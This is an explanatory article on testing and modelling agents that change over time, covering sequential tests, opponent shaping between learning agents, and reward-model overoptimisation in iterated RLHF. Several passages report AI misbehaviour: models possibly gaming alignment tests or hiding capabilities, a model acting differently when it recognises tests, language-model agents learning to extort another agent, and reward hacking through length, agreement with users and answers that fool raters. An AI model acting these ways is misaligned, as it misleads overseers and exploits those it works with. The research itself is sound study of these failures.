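| 0.1 | 0.05 | 320 | 48 | 0.0003 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 1,600 | 74 | 0.00006 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 1,280 | 192 | 0.00004 |

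Cutting the tolerated error from 5% to 1% takes only 26 more trials against a fixed opponent, but 1,280 more against one that might change. The tester needs the larger number even if the opponent never changes, because the results can't rule out a change that hasn't happened yet.

These figures show only how the requirements scale. Lyu and Xu prove their result for margins up to an eighth of 1 − q, which is 0.025 for a target of 0.8. At that margin the formula gives 5,120 trials, and they prove that the true requirement is between a sixteenth of that number and 65 times it. In the stone game above, the first practice game lowers the value by 0.009, nearly thirty times the limit in the first row, and 12 games use up the whole margin.

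A tester with several strategies to choose from also has to find a good one. In Lyu and Xu's extended procedure, the tester gives each strategy a short trial, lengthens the trials with each pass through the list, and runs SPAR on the first strategy that does well. Finding this strategy takes relatively few games, and the tester usually spends most of the games verifying it. If several strategies exploit the same weakness, trying one can also teach the agent to resist the others.

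In one simulation, the target win rate was 0.60. A strategy's win rate fell from 0.65 to 0.62 after its 100th win, then to 0.50 after 100,000 wins. SPAR selected the strategy while it still met the target in 97.1% of runs, compared with 53.3% for a standard sequential test. Some of this difference arises because Lyu and Xu set the standard test to detect a win rate of 0.65. When the win rate is 0.62, the evidence in that test tends to count against the strategy, even though the strategy meets the target.

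### Rock-paper-scissors against a bot that counts

Lyu and Xu also used recorded matches between 21 people and a rock-paper-scissors bot, from an earlier experiment by Brockbank and Vul. The bot counts how often its opponent repeats a move, switches to the move that beats it (rock to paper), or switches to the move it beats (rock to scissors). It predicts that the opponent will do whichever has been most common so far, and plays the move that beats the one it predicts.

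Suppose a person playing rock-paper-scissors has repeated their last move 40 times, switched to the move that beats it 33 times, and switched to the move that loses to it 26 times. After rock, the bot expects rock again and plays paper, so switching to scissors wins. A tester who takes over can win 14 times in a row by always switching to the move that loses to their last one. The count for that switch is then also 40, so the bot guesses between the two and the tester has an even chance of winning the next round. After that round the count is 41, and the strategy stops working.

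The researchers replayed each match from the end of round 100, letting their procedure choose the remaining moves with these three habits as the strategies. Draws counted as losses. With a target of 0.55 and up to 80 more rounds, the procedure selected a strategy that still met the target in 8.81% of replays, using 72.9 rounds on average. The standard sequential test did so in 4.76% of replays, using 77.4 rounds. Since the procedure makes a wrong selection at most 5% of the time, at least 86% of replays ended with no selection.

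With 200 rounds available, the rate of correct selections dropped to 1.55%, and the three competing methods always abstained. The larger budget had lengthened the procedure's first trial from 2 rounds to 32, which was enough to erase a lead of 14 rounds. So more testing did make the result worse here, although a tester with 200 rounds could have stopped at 80. A tester who knew how the bot counts could have done far better than any of these methods by changing moves as the counts changed.

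### How long a safety assessment lasts

AI developers test a model and then train its successor, sometimes on the failures the tests found, so the tests can change the next model. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra points out that this makes it hard to interpret the results companies report on tests of alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend), because training may simply have taught the model to game the tests. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) adds that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead.

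An assessment can also expire without anyone gaming it, for example if it relies on a model's capabilities being limited. In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models as low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, agreed as a best guess in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their main reason was that the models' capabilities were limited, not Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They thought the evidence was far too weak to rule out misalignment with confidence.

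Limited capability is in one way a better reason to think a model is safe than good behaviour in tests, because adapting to the tests doesn't enable a model to carry out a harmful plan that is beyond its abilities. This reason fails if the model is hiding what it can do. Developers are also working to remove the limit. When Anthropic trains a more capable model, the review's main reason no longer applies to it, even if the safeguards are the same and the review was right about the models it covered. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

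METR's other reviews show how quickly this can happen. In May, METR (2026) agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development was very low. It found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate and relied on later signs that the model couldn't automate this work in key fields. Its agreement covered only Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models. By November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk from the models of 15 July low instead of very low, and found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

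Such a verdict holds for roughly the margin divided by the speed at which the margin shrinks, like Δ/λ for a strategy. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. A dangerous capability that was ten months away at the old pace would be five months away at the new one. No one has measured that distance, though, and progress on well-specified tasks may not match progress on the abilities that matter for harm.

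Assessors have limited their verdicts in different ways. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* gives an assessment window of 16 February to 16 March. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that its assessment of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would also apply to future models within a specified scope. Tying a verdict to capability, as in the May review, makes the most sense when the verdict is based on limited capability. This requires measuring capability reliably, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that this is getting harder.

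### Where the analogy fails

The theorem assumes that the opponent can change after every trial, including the last. An AI model doesn't change this way once its developer stops training it. Testers can run thousands of copies at once, none of which learns from the others, and the developer can release exactly the version they tested. The smaller numbers for a fixed opponent then apply, and testers don't need a secret stopping time. After each update, the developer has to repeat the tests and also check the monitors, since a probe can become inaccurate if the model changes and the probe doesn't.

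The theorem's worst case also involves an opponent that changes at the most damaging moment. Developers mostly retrain models to improve them, and their schedule has little to do with misleading an assessor. An assessor who knows the schedule can wait to test the final version.

Repairs to AI models don't always last either. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI as saying it found that these two models had become less resistant to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions). OpenAI then adjusted which high-risk requests the models refuse. A weakness that an earlier version had largely lost can therefore return, and SPAR's guarantee doesn't cover a value that keeps crossing the target.

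The theorem fits safeguards against human misuse better. People who want a model's help with something forbidden learn from every attempt, because they can see which requests get through and reword the ones that don't. The required reliability is also much higher than 0.8. If a filter has to stop 99.9% of attempts and currently stops 99.95%, the formula gives about 80,000 trials at a tolerated error of 5%, and the filter's success rate could fall by only about six billionths per trial. Attackers who share a working method would use up that margin almost immediately.

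A model that never changes can still mislead testers if it recognises their tests. OpenAI saw more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra than in its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. Such a model follows a fixed policy but behaves differently in tests than in ordinary use, much as driver B yielded less often in heavy traffic. More tests of the same kind would only measure its behaviour in tests more precisely. To learn how it behaves in ordinary use, testers need trials that the model can't distinguish from real work.

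## Modelling how other agents learn

The main remedy for models that go out of date is to predict how the other agent will change, as well as what it does now. For example, a rock-paper-scissors player who knows how the counting bot works can predict each change in its play without losing rounds to find out. The remedy works in some experiments, but it depends on assumptions about how the other agent learns. An agent that can predict how another will learn can also steer that learning.

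### Five responses to change

Hernandez-Leal and colleagues sort the methods for dealing with changing agents into five groups. They use "opponent" for any other agent, including a partner, as does most of this literature.

| Response | Idea | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | Average all past behaviour | Any lasting change |
| Forget | Give recent behaviour more weight | Change that is faster than the forgetting, or that leaves no trace |
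| Respond to known types | Prepare a reply to each type on a list and work out which one is present | A type that is not on the list |
| Learn a model | Fit a new model when behaviour shifts, and keep the old ones | Frequent changes, or an opponent that reasons about the learner |
| Reason about the other's reasoning | Reply to the policy that the opponent would choose, given its own model of the learner | A wrong guess about where the opponent's reasoning starts |

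Suppose an opponent in a repeated prisoner's dilemma cooperates in 90 of the first 100 rounds, and in only 20% of rounds after that. Fictitious play, which averages the whole record, still estimates the cooperation rate at 78% after 20 more rounds. A method that averages only the last 20 rounds estimates it at about 20%. However, the 20-round average has a larger random error while the opponent's rate stays at 90%, about 7 percentage points compared with 3 for a 100-round average. It also lags behind gradual change, and is about ten points too high if the cooperation rate falls by one point per round.

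Some methods vary how fast an agent learns. In one, called "win or learn fast", the agent changes its policy quickly when it is losing and slowly when it is winning. If two agents both use this method, their policies converge in simple games, but convergence is not guaranteed if one of them learns differently.

Forgetting old data doesn't help if the change doesn't show up in the new data. Suppose the opponent switches from always defecting to tit-for-tat. A learner that defects every round sees only defection before and after the switch, so it misses the chance to cooperate. A method called R-max# therefore keeps returning to situations it has not visited recently, even though it does badly in some rounds as a result.

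A list of types allows much faster reactions. If a learner knows that its opponent switches at random between tit-for-tat and two other strategies, it can prepare a reply to each and needs only a few rounds to recognise which one it faces. If the opponent adopts a fourth strategy, the learner will keep choosing among three wrong replies. Minimax-Q is an extreme case that prepares for only one type, an opponent that tries to minimise the learner's reward. In a zero-sum game, this makes it safe however the opponent changes, but it can miss easy gains against a weak opponent.

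Methods that learn models start without a list of opponent models and build one. They detect when the current model stops fitting the opponent's behaviour, learn a new one, and can reuse an old model if the opponent returns to an earlier strategy. They assume that the opponent keeps each strategy for a while, so an opponent that knew this could switch as soon as the learner had modelled its current strategy.

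A learner in the last group guesses how a simple opponent would play, works out the best response to that, then the best response to the best response, and so on. This process has no natural end, so the learner has to stop somewhere. Such reasoning is different from predicting how an opponent learns, and five of the seven entries for this group in the survey's list assume an opponent that does not adapt at all.

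### Misjudging opponents that never change

A modelling method can fail even when the opponent's strategy never changes. *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2025) examines a successful method for games with hidden information, such as poker. Before play starts, the method draws a small number of candidate strategies at random. During play, it weights each candidate by how well it fits the play so far and uses the weighted average as its model of the opponent.

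Suppose the opponent plays rock, paper and scissors equally often, and the candidates are:

| Candidate | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 3 | 20% | 30% | 50% |

The plain average of the three candidates is exactly right. But the method updates the weights by Bayes' rule, and candidate 1 fits the record slightly better than either of the others, so its weight approaches 100%. The model then predicts rock 20% of the time, and playing more rounds doesn't correct the error. The best response to that model is to play scissors every round, for an expected gain of 0.2. The actual expected gain is zero, and an opponent who noticed the pattern could win every round.

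The method fails because its candidate strategies do not include the opponent's real one, so its beliefs assign that strategy zero probability (they lack a "grain of truth"). Adding candidates would reduce the error, but the number of possible strategies grows exponentially with the size of the game. Ganzfried proposes searching the whole strategy space instead, and shows that this finds the opponent's real strategy if the observations are informative enough.

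An accurate model may also bring little benefit. In *StratFormer*, Caen, Winands and Soemers (2026) trained a neural network to model and exploit opponents in a six-card version of poker. Against twelve fixed opponents, it won an average of 0.106 big blinds (a standard unit of betting) per hand more than an equilibrium strategy did. Nearly two thirds of the total gain came from one very aggressive opponent. The network did worse than the equilibrium strategy against four opponents, including the three that played closest to equilibrium, though two of those four differences were within the margin of error.

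In *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, Petran and Edelkamp (2027) studied agents that compete for food on a map they can only partly see. One agent had a module that predicted which food its opponent was heading for. Its advantage carried over to an unfamiliar opponent that also collected food, but disappeared against one that followed the agent instead, because predictions about food were then useless. Some of the advantage came from steadier training, and on one map it remained when Petran and Edelkamp blanked out the predictions.

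### Adding the other agent's next step

Many learning agents improve by gradient steps. They estimate how a small change to their policy would affect their reward, then adjust the policy slightly in the direction that increases it. A naive learner does this while treating the other agent's policy as fixed. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced LOLA, which adds a term for how the learner's policy affects the other agent's next gradient step.

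A small example shows where the term comes from. B does A a favour in a fraction b of rounds, and A returns a fraction a of those favours. A favour costs the giver 1 and is worth 3 to the receiver. Average earnings per round are

V_A = 3b − ab

V_B = 3ab − b

If A is naive, it treats b as fixed. The slope of V_A with respect to a is −b, so A returns fewer and fewer favours. The slope of V_B with respect to b is 3a − 1, so B becomes more generous while A returns more than a third of the favours, and less generous once A returns less than a third. Eventually both stop doing favours and earn nothing.

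A LOLA agent takes into account that B is about to move b by η(3a − 1), where η is the size of B's steps. It therefore maximises V_A at the value b will have after that move. This gives

slope for A = ∂V_A/∂a + η × ∂V_A/∂b × ∂²V_B/∂a∂b

The first term is the ordinary gradient. The extra term is the product of the size of B's steps, how much A gains when B becomes more generous, and how strongly A's policy changes the direction in which B learns. If a and b are both 0.5 and η is 0.1, the ordinary term is −0.5 and the extra term is 0.1 × 2.5 × 3 = 0.75. The total slope is +0.25, so A returns more favours and B learns to do more of them. With many parameters, the derivatives become vectors and matrices, but the rule has the same form.

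However, A does not become generous. The only point where neither agent would change is a = 1/3 and b = 0.8. At that point, A earns 2.13 per round and B still earns nothing, because B gains only as much from the favours it receives as it loses by doing favours.

Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with −1 each for mutual cooperation, −2 each for mutual defection, and 0 and −3 when only one agent defects. Each policy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. In 50 training runs, pairs of naive learners mostly learned to defect and earned −1.98 per round. Pairs of LOLA agents earned −1.06 and played tit-for-tat 81% of the time, compared with 20.8% for the naive pairs. The researchers also paired different kinds of agent:

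| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 1 earns | Agent 2 earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Naive | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| LOLA | Naive | −1.28 | −1.54 |
| LOLA | LOLA | −1.04 | −1.04 |
| Second-order LOLA | LOLA | −1.17 | −1.14 |

The naive learner earned less than the LOLA agent, but more than it would have earned against another naive learner. Second-order LOLA, which assumes that the other agent uses LOLA, gained nothing from the extra level of reasoning.

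In these tests the LOLA agents had direct access to each other's policies, which rivals would normally hide. Foerster and colleagues also tried estimating the other agent's policy from its recent actions, in a game where two agents collect coloured coins and can cooperate by leaving each other's colour alone. About 80% of the coins LOLA agents picked up were their own colour when they had full access, compared with about 60% when they used estimated policies. Naive learners picked up coins regardless of colour.

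### When both agents anticipate each other

LOLA assumes that the other agent is a naive learner, so when both agents use LOLA, both assumptions are wrong. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) traces LOLA's failures to the way each agent pushes ahead and expects the other to give way. As a result, LOLA can drive agents away from stable outcomes that naive learners would have reached.

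An obvious fix is to assume that the opponent also uses LOLA, then that it expects a LOLA opponent, and so on. *COLA* (Willi, Letcher and colleagues, 2022) measured the mismatch between the step each agent expects and the step the other would take. In one test game, more levels of reasoning made the predictions far better when agents learned slowly and far worse when they learned fast. Going from first-order to sixth-order LOLA cut the mismatch from 0.08 to 0.000002 with a step size of 0.1, but raised it from 128 to 131,072 with a step size of 1.

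Willi and colleagues avoided the regress by training neural networks to produce a pair of steps, each based on a correct prediction of the other. These agents coped with a wider range of step sizes. In the prisoner's dilemma, their total reward was nearly the highest possible, though they did not learn tit-for-tat. They could still leave stable outcomes, so LOLA's false assumption cannot fully explain that fault. The method also requires full knowledge of the other agent's rewards and policy.

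*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022) removes the need to specify the other agent's learning rule by treating that agent's learning as part of a longer game. Each move in the longer game is a whole episode of the original. The agent chooses a policy for the episode and collects the reward, and then the other agent updates its own policy. The other agent's policy is part of the state, as driver B's patience was in the merging example, so the agent can learn by trial and error how its current policy affects what the other agent learns over many episodes, whereas LOLA looks only one learning step ahead. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) simplifies the approach to a single network, called SHAPER, whose memory carries over from one episode to the next.

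Researchers call this kind of influence opponent shaping. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), the 2022 method, M-FOS, begins with something like tit-for-tat to encourage a naive learner to cooperate. Its later behaviour depends on its training. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) reports that M-FOS commonly learns to exploit its opponents if it trains against naive learners, and learns to reciprocate if it trains against another M-FOS agent.

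### From adaptation to extortion to cooperation

These methods require either knowing the other agent's learning rule or dividing agents into fast, naive learners and a slower one that watches them. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026), from the same Google group as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, avoids both requirements. Its agents trained on prisoner's dilemmas of 100 rounds. In each round, both agents scored 1 if they cooperated and 0 if they defected. If only one defected, it scored 2 and the cooperator lost 1.

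Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy defined by five random probabilities of cooperating. The agents did not know which kind of opponent they faced, but they could remember the whole game so far. They could adapt within a game by responding to its history, which AI researchers call in-context learning, and between games, when training changed their networks.

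Weis and colleagues used two training methods. The first, a standard one, treated other agents as part of the environment. The second trained a network to predict the next moves and rewards, used it to simulate 15 rounds ahead, and favoured the actions that did best in the simulation. After each batch of games, they retrained this network on all the games so far, which tends to make training steadier when a model affects the data it is trained on. Both methods led to cooperation across ten random seeds.

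They then removed parts of the set-up to see which ones mattered. When the agents were told at the start of each game whether their opponent used a fixed strategy, and which one, they ended up defecting against each other. The same happened when they trained only against another learner. In both cases, they had little reason to work out during a game what kind of opponent they faced. For the simulation method, removing the fixed strategies also meant replacing its initial training data, so that comparison changed two things. But the standard method used no such data, and its agents also ended up defecting.

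The researchers reproduced the process in separate steps:

1. They trained an agent only against fixed strategies. It learned to identify its opponent's strategy and find the best response within a single game.
2. They froze that agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion, which means making cooperation just worthwhile for the other side while keeping most of the gain, as A does in the favours example. The extorter from the standard method earned about 1.25 per round, more than mutual cooperation pays. The one from the simulation method earned about 0.9, with a larger share than its victim.
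3. They let two extorters train against each other. Each rewarded the other for cooperating, so both cooperated more within each game. Training then reinforced this, and both became more cooperative from one game to the next.

In the full experiment, the fixed strategies give agents a continuing reason to adapt within games. Agents that adapt this way can be extorted, and mutual extortion turns into cooperation.

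The third step was less reliable with the standard method. In five runs, its extorters moved towards cooperation at first, but some later ended up defecting, depending on the random seed. The networks were also small and played only one game. Weis and colleagues suggest that large AI models could learn to cooperate in the same way, because they already adapt to what they read and train on varied data. The experiment makes this plausible, but nobody has yet shown it for such models in richer settings.

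### Language models that shape other language models

In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) tested shaping on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Two copies played games of 20 rounds, choosing each move by producing a single word or letter. The naive copy updated after every game, while the shaper updated only after five, so its training rewarded it for how its play affected the naive copy's updates. The shaper's prompt contained the last round's moves and a count of all earlier outcomes.

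The experiments used several standard games. In chicken, each player wants the other to swerve, but both do worst if neither does. In a stag hunt, both do best by hunting a stag together, but hunting a hare is safer. The table gives average rewards per round after training, over five seeds for the shapers.

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
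| Matching pennies | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a cooperative shaper | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

The shaper's opponent in the prisoner's dilemma could have secured at least 1 per round by always defecting, but it learned to cooperate with the shaper, which nearly always defected. The shaper first cut its own cooperation sharply, then held it steady for a while, which kept the opponent cooperating, and then slowly reduced it further. Opponents that started out less cooperative needed a longer period of encouragement, but the shaper still earned between 3.95 and 3.99 against them.

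In the last row, Garcia Segura and colleagues changed the shaper's rewards so that it gained most from mutual cooperation. The opponent, whose rewards stayed the same, did almost three times as well as it would have against a naive learner. Whether shaping harmed the opponent therefore depended on the shaper's rewards.

Giving one of two naive learners a summary of all the moves so far was not enough to produce the effect. The results are still narrow in scope. Each shaper had trained with the opponent it faced in the final test, so the experiment doesn't show that a shaper could steer an unfamiliar agent. These copies also couldn't negotiate, threaten or make promises, as real language models can.

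### Unknown and changing learning rules

In practice, an agent rarely knows how another agent learns. A company negotiating with a rival's AI system may see the system's offers, but not its training method, its step size or whether it updates at all. LOLA does not address this beyond assuming that the other agent is a naive learner.

Newer methods, such as the learning rule DUOS, do better. Lee, Wang and colleagues found DUOS by trial and error (*Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, 2026). In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, DUOS changes an agent's policy after every 20-round match, using only the agent's own payoffs and the moves it has seen. After 50 matches, a naive learner was cooperating in 92.9% of rounds and the DUOS agent in 16.4%.

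To check that learning was responsible, Lee and colleagues replayed the matches with the DUOS agent's policy fixed at its final version from the first match. The naive learner then cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds. Its earlier cooperation had therefore depended on how the DUOS agent's policy changed over the matches, not on the final policy alone. Two DUOS agents cooperated with each other in 99.8% of the final rounds.

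DUOS doesn't need access to the opponent's learning rule during play, but it was trained against opponents similar to those in the tests. Naive learners made up 40% of its initial training opponents and copies of itself another 40%. The naive learner in the tests learned faster than any in training, so the rule tolerates some variation. DUOS had the highest average score in a tournament of five games, but it came fifth in the stag hunt. In the coin game, the rule was almost the same as ordinary learning and showed no sign of shaping.

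When shapers played chicken against each other in the tournament, M-FOS and SHAPER drove straight on, DUOS did not yield to them, and they mostly crashed. Lee and colleagues suggest that the two older methods had learned mainly to exploit, because they had trained only against naive learners. Both also did badly in chicken against copies of themselves. Training can therefore lead an agent to assume that others are naive, even when that assumption isn't written into the algorithm.

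Learning rules can also change. An opponent might learn faster after a loss, or its owner might replace the training method. The experiment by Weis and colleagues comes closest to testing this. Training changed their agents' networks and therefore how the agents adapted within a game, so each agent faced an opponent whose way of learning was changing. The agents still came to cooperate, but they were all of the same kind and changed gradually. An abrupt change in a learning rule would raise the same problem as an abrupt change of policy, and it would be harder to detect, because a learning rule can be inferred only from how behaviour changes over many rounds.

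### Protection against steering

Knowing how another agent learns is as useful for manipulating it as for predicting it. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) applies opponent shaping to an opponent's beliefs instead of its policy. The shaping agent's reward determines whether it moves those beliefs towards cooperation, concealment or confusion. The method worked in some controlled tests, but in richer games with hidden roles it was sensitive to technical settings.

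One defence is to limit losses. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues describe M-Qubed, an algorithm that normally learns from its rewards but switches to a cautious strategy once its total loss passes a set threshold. In the language-model experiment, a similar rule could have made the exploited copy return to defection and earn at least 1 per round.

But too much caution could prevent cooperation. In the experiment by Weis and colleagues, agents came to cooperate because they were vulnerable to extortion, and an agent that defected at the first loss might never do so.

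A limit on losses also fails against a more moderate shaper. In the favours example, once A has settled on returning a third of the favours, B earns nothing, the same as if it did no favours at all. B therefore has no loss to detect, even though A takes the whole gain from their cooperation. To get a share, B would have to notice that A returns only as many favours as B's learning requires, and start demanding more.

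## Reward models that go out of date during training

Developers train language models with a reward model, which is trained to predict human judgements of an AI model's outputs and is used to score those outputs during training. Training changes the outputs, so the reward model soon has to score answers unlike any it learned from. If the developer retrains it on the new answers, the language model is producing the data that its own reward model learns from, and so can influence what the reward model learns, even if nobody planned for it to.

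### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, describe three steps, which normally follow some training on example answers:

1. The AI model writes two answers to each of many prompts, and people choose the better one.
2. The developer trains a reward model on these choices. It gives every answer a score, and the difference between two scores predicts which answer people will choose.
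3. The developer trains the AI model, by reinforcement learning, to write answers that score highly.

The standard formula for the second step is

probability that people prefer answer 1 = 1 / (1 + e^(score 2 − score 1))

If answer 1 scores 2 and answer 2 scores 1, the reward model predicts that people will prefer answer 1 with probability 73%.

In the third step, developers usually subtract a penalty from the score:

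reward = score − β × ln(new probability of the answer / original probability)

The average of the logarithm over the new model's answers is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how far the AI model has moved from its starting point. The number β sets how large the penalty is for moving.

A reward model is a model of human judges that the developer fitted to their judgments of answers from an earlier version of the AI model. It can become inaccurate even if the judges' tastes stay the same, because the answers they would have to judge change. Driver A's model of driver B failed in a similar way when A began to drive at rush hour. But A's commute changed for reasons unrelated to the model of B, whereas the reward model's scores cause the change in the answers.

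### Why training favours overrated answers

Suppose some of an AI model's answers to a question are long and sound confident but contain mistakes. The reward model was trained on hardly any answers like these, and it overrates them because most of the long, confident answers in its training data were good.

| Kind of answer | Original share | True quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequate | 60% | 6 | 6 |
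| Careful | 39% | 8 | 8 |
| Padded | 1% | 3 | 10 |

For a given β, the policy with the highest reward multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(score/β), then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

| Penalty | Share of padded answers | Average score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1% | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| β = 2 | 4% | 7.4 | 7.1 |
| β = 1 | 14% | 8.0 | 7.0 |
| β = 0.5 | 58% | 9.1 | 5.1 |

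Before training, the average score matches the average quality, so a test on the original answers would show almost nothing wrong. A little training helps, because it mostly replaces adequate answers with careful ones. With a weaker penalty, the score keeps rising while the answers become worse than at the start.

Selection also favours overrated answers when the errors are random. If eight answers are equally good and the reward model's errors average zero with a standard deviation of 1, the answer with the highest score is overrated by about 1.4 on average.

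In practice the errors are often systematic. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists features that training exaggerates, such as length, agreement with the user and an authoritative tone. People tended to approve of answers with these features, and an AI model can learn to produce the features more easily than it can learn to give better answers.

The classic measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a "gold" reward model in place of human judges, so they could check true quality throughout training. The score from the ordinary reward model kept rising while the gold score eventually fell, which is known as reward overoptimisation. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the curve

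gold score = d × (a − b × ln d)

where d is the square root of the divergence, and a and b depend on the reward model's size and training data. On this curve, an AI model that moves about 2.7 times as far as the best distance loses everything it had gained. The penalty did not measurably improve the gold score at a given divergence.

Later work extended these results. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits methods that train directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) added the amount of data. With a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, performance grew roughly as

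√(the smaller of ln M and K)

where M is the number of human comparisons and K is the divergence that the developer allows. Once K is large enough for the data to be the limit, doubling performance takes the fourth power of the number of comparisons, ignoring constants. A developer with a thousand comparisons would need a trillion.

A reward model can also go out of date by becoming less able to tell answers apart. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) points out that an AI model's answers become closer in quality as it improves, and that reward models are less reliable on close comparisons. Even if the reward model doesn't overrate any particular kind of answer, its scores become less useful for training.

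### Refitting the reward model

The common remedy is to collect human choices between the AI model's latest answers, refit the reward model on them, and train the AI model again.

Wolf and colleagues tested four rounds of refitting the reward model and training against it, using a 410-million-parameter language model and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model to score the results. Overoptimisation decreased from round to round, but some remained after the fourth, and most of the improvement came in the first three. Refitting on the pooled data from every round worked much better than using only the latest data. Restarting each round from the original language model was also reliable, though it limited how far training could go. When training continued from the previous round's model, it often failed to recover from early overoptimisation.

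Refitting has helped in robotics too. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes a system that uses the robot's own attempts to refit its reward model, which estimates the probability of success. Two rounds raised the success rate from 64% to 84% on one task and from 60% to 86% on another, 8 to 12 points more than with a fixed reward model. Another system uses a retrained judge only if the judge passes an accuracy check on data it has not seen.

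Refitting creates a new problem, though. The AI model's answers determine what the next reward model learns, and ordinary training ignores this influence.

### Alignment collapse

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, analyse what happens when training alternates between updating the AI model and updating its reward model. A simple example shows how this can go wrong even if every refit is exact.

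Suppose that quality depends only on length. An answer of y hundred words has quality 4y − y², which peaks at 200 words and falls to zero at 400. The reward model is too simple to represent this curve because it only multiplies the length by a number, w. After each round, the developer refits w so that the score of the current answers equals their quality, which makes w equal to 4 − y. The AI model then changes its answer length slightly in whichever direction raises the score, with w held fixed.

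| Length | Score after refitting | True quality | Usual gradient | Missing term | Full gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 3 | 3 | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| 200 words | 4 | 4 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| 300 words | 3 | 3 | 1 | −3 | −2 |
| 400 words | 0 | 0 | 0 | −4 | −4 |

The usual gradient is w, so training lengthens the answers as long as w is positive. It goes past the best length and stops at 400 words, where the answers are worthless. After every refit, the reward model is exactly right about the current answers but wrong about slightly longer ones, which it hasn't been trained on yet. The last reward model is performatively stable.

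The missing term is the effect of the AI model's answers on the next refit. Each extra hundred words lowers w by 1, which lowers the score by y. In general,

full gradient = ∂J/∂θ + ∂J/∂φ × dφ/dθ

where J is the average score minus the penalty for moving, θ stands for the AI model's parameters, and φ for the reward model's parameters after it has been refitted to that AI model's answers. Standard training uses only ∂J/∂θ. Gauthier and colleagues call the rest the parameter-steering term, and they call the failure that can follow from leaving it out alignment collapse. LOLA's extra term has the same form, since it measures how one agent's policy changes another agent's next learning step.

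In the example, making training take account of its influence over the reward model protects the reward model, even though opponent shaping often led to exploitation. It works because the refitted score always equals the true quality of the current answers, so the only way to raise the next score is to write better answers. This depends on accurate labels. If people can be fooled, the refitted score reflects their mistaken opinion, and the full gradient favours answers that fool them.

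### The proposed penalty

Gauthier and colleagues' method, foresighted policy optimisation (FPO), adds an approximation of the missing term to the reward, because the exact term is too expensive to compute for a large model. In its simplest form, the correction to an answer's reward is

−(score − true quality) × (sensitivity of the score)²

where the sensitivity is the size of the score's gradient with respect to the reward model's parameters. Overrated answers lose reward and underrated ones gain it.

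This formula requires the true quality, which the developer doesn't know. Gauthier and colleagues therefore propose a second version that compares the two latest reward models. If refitting has just cut an answer's score from 5.0 to 4.6, the earlier model probably overrated it, so the method lowers the answer's reward further.

They first tried FPO in a simulation with a known measure of quality and a small neural network as the reward model. Ordinary training moved towards the best answer and then drifted away from it, while the version of FPO that uses the true quality reached it. Two simpler changes also largely fixed ordinary training: giving the reward model layers of 256 units instead of 32, and keeping all past data. Keeping only the latest 500 samples instead of the latest one did not reliably help. The results agree with Wolf and colleagues' finding about pooled data. A developer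 would probably want to try both changes before adding a new penalty.

The language-model experiment used Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta. In each of 500 rounds, the model wrote eight short answers to a prompt, and training made one of them more likely. This was the answer with the highest score in ordinary training and the one with the highest corrected score in FPO. A frozen copy of the same Llama model stood in for human judges. Another AI model then compared how the trained models answered 817 questions designed to test truthfulness.

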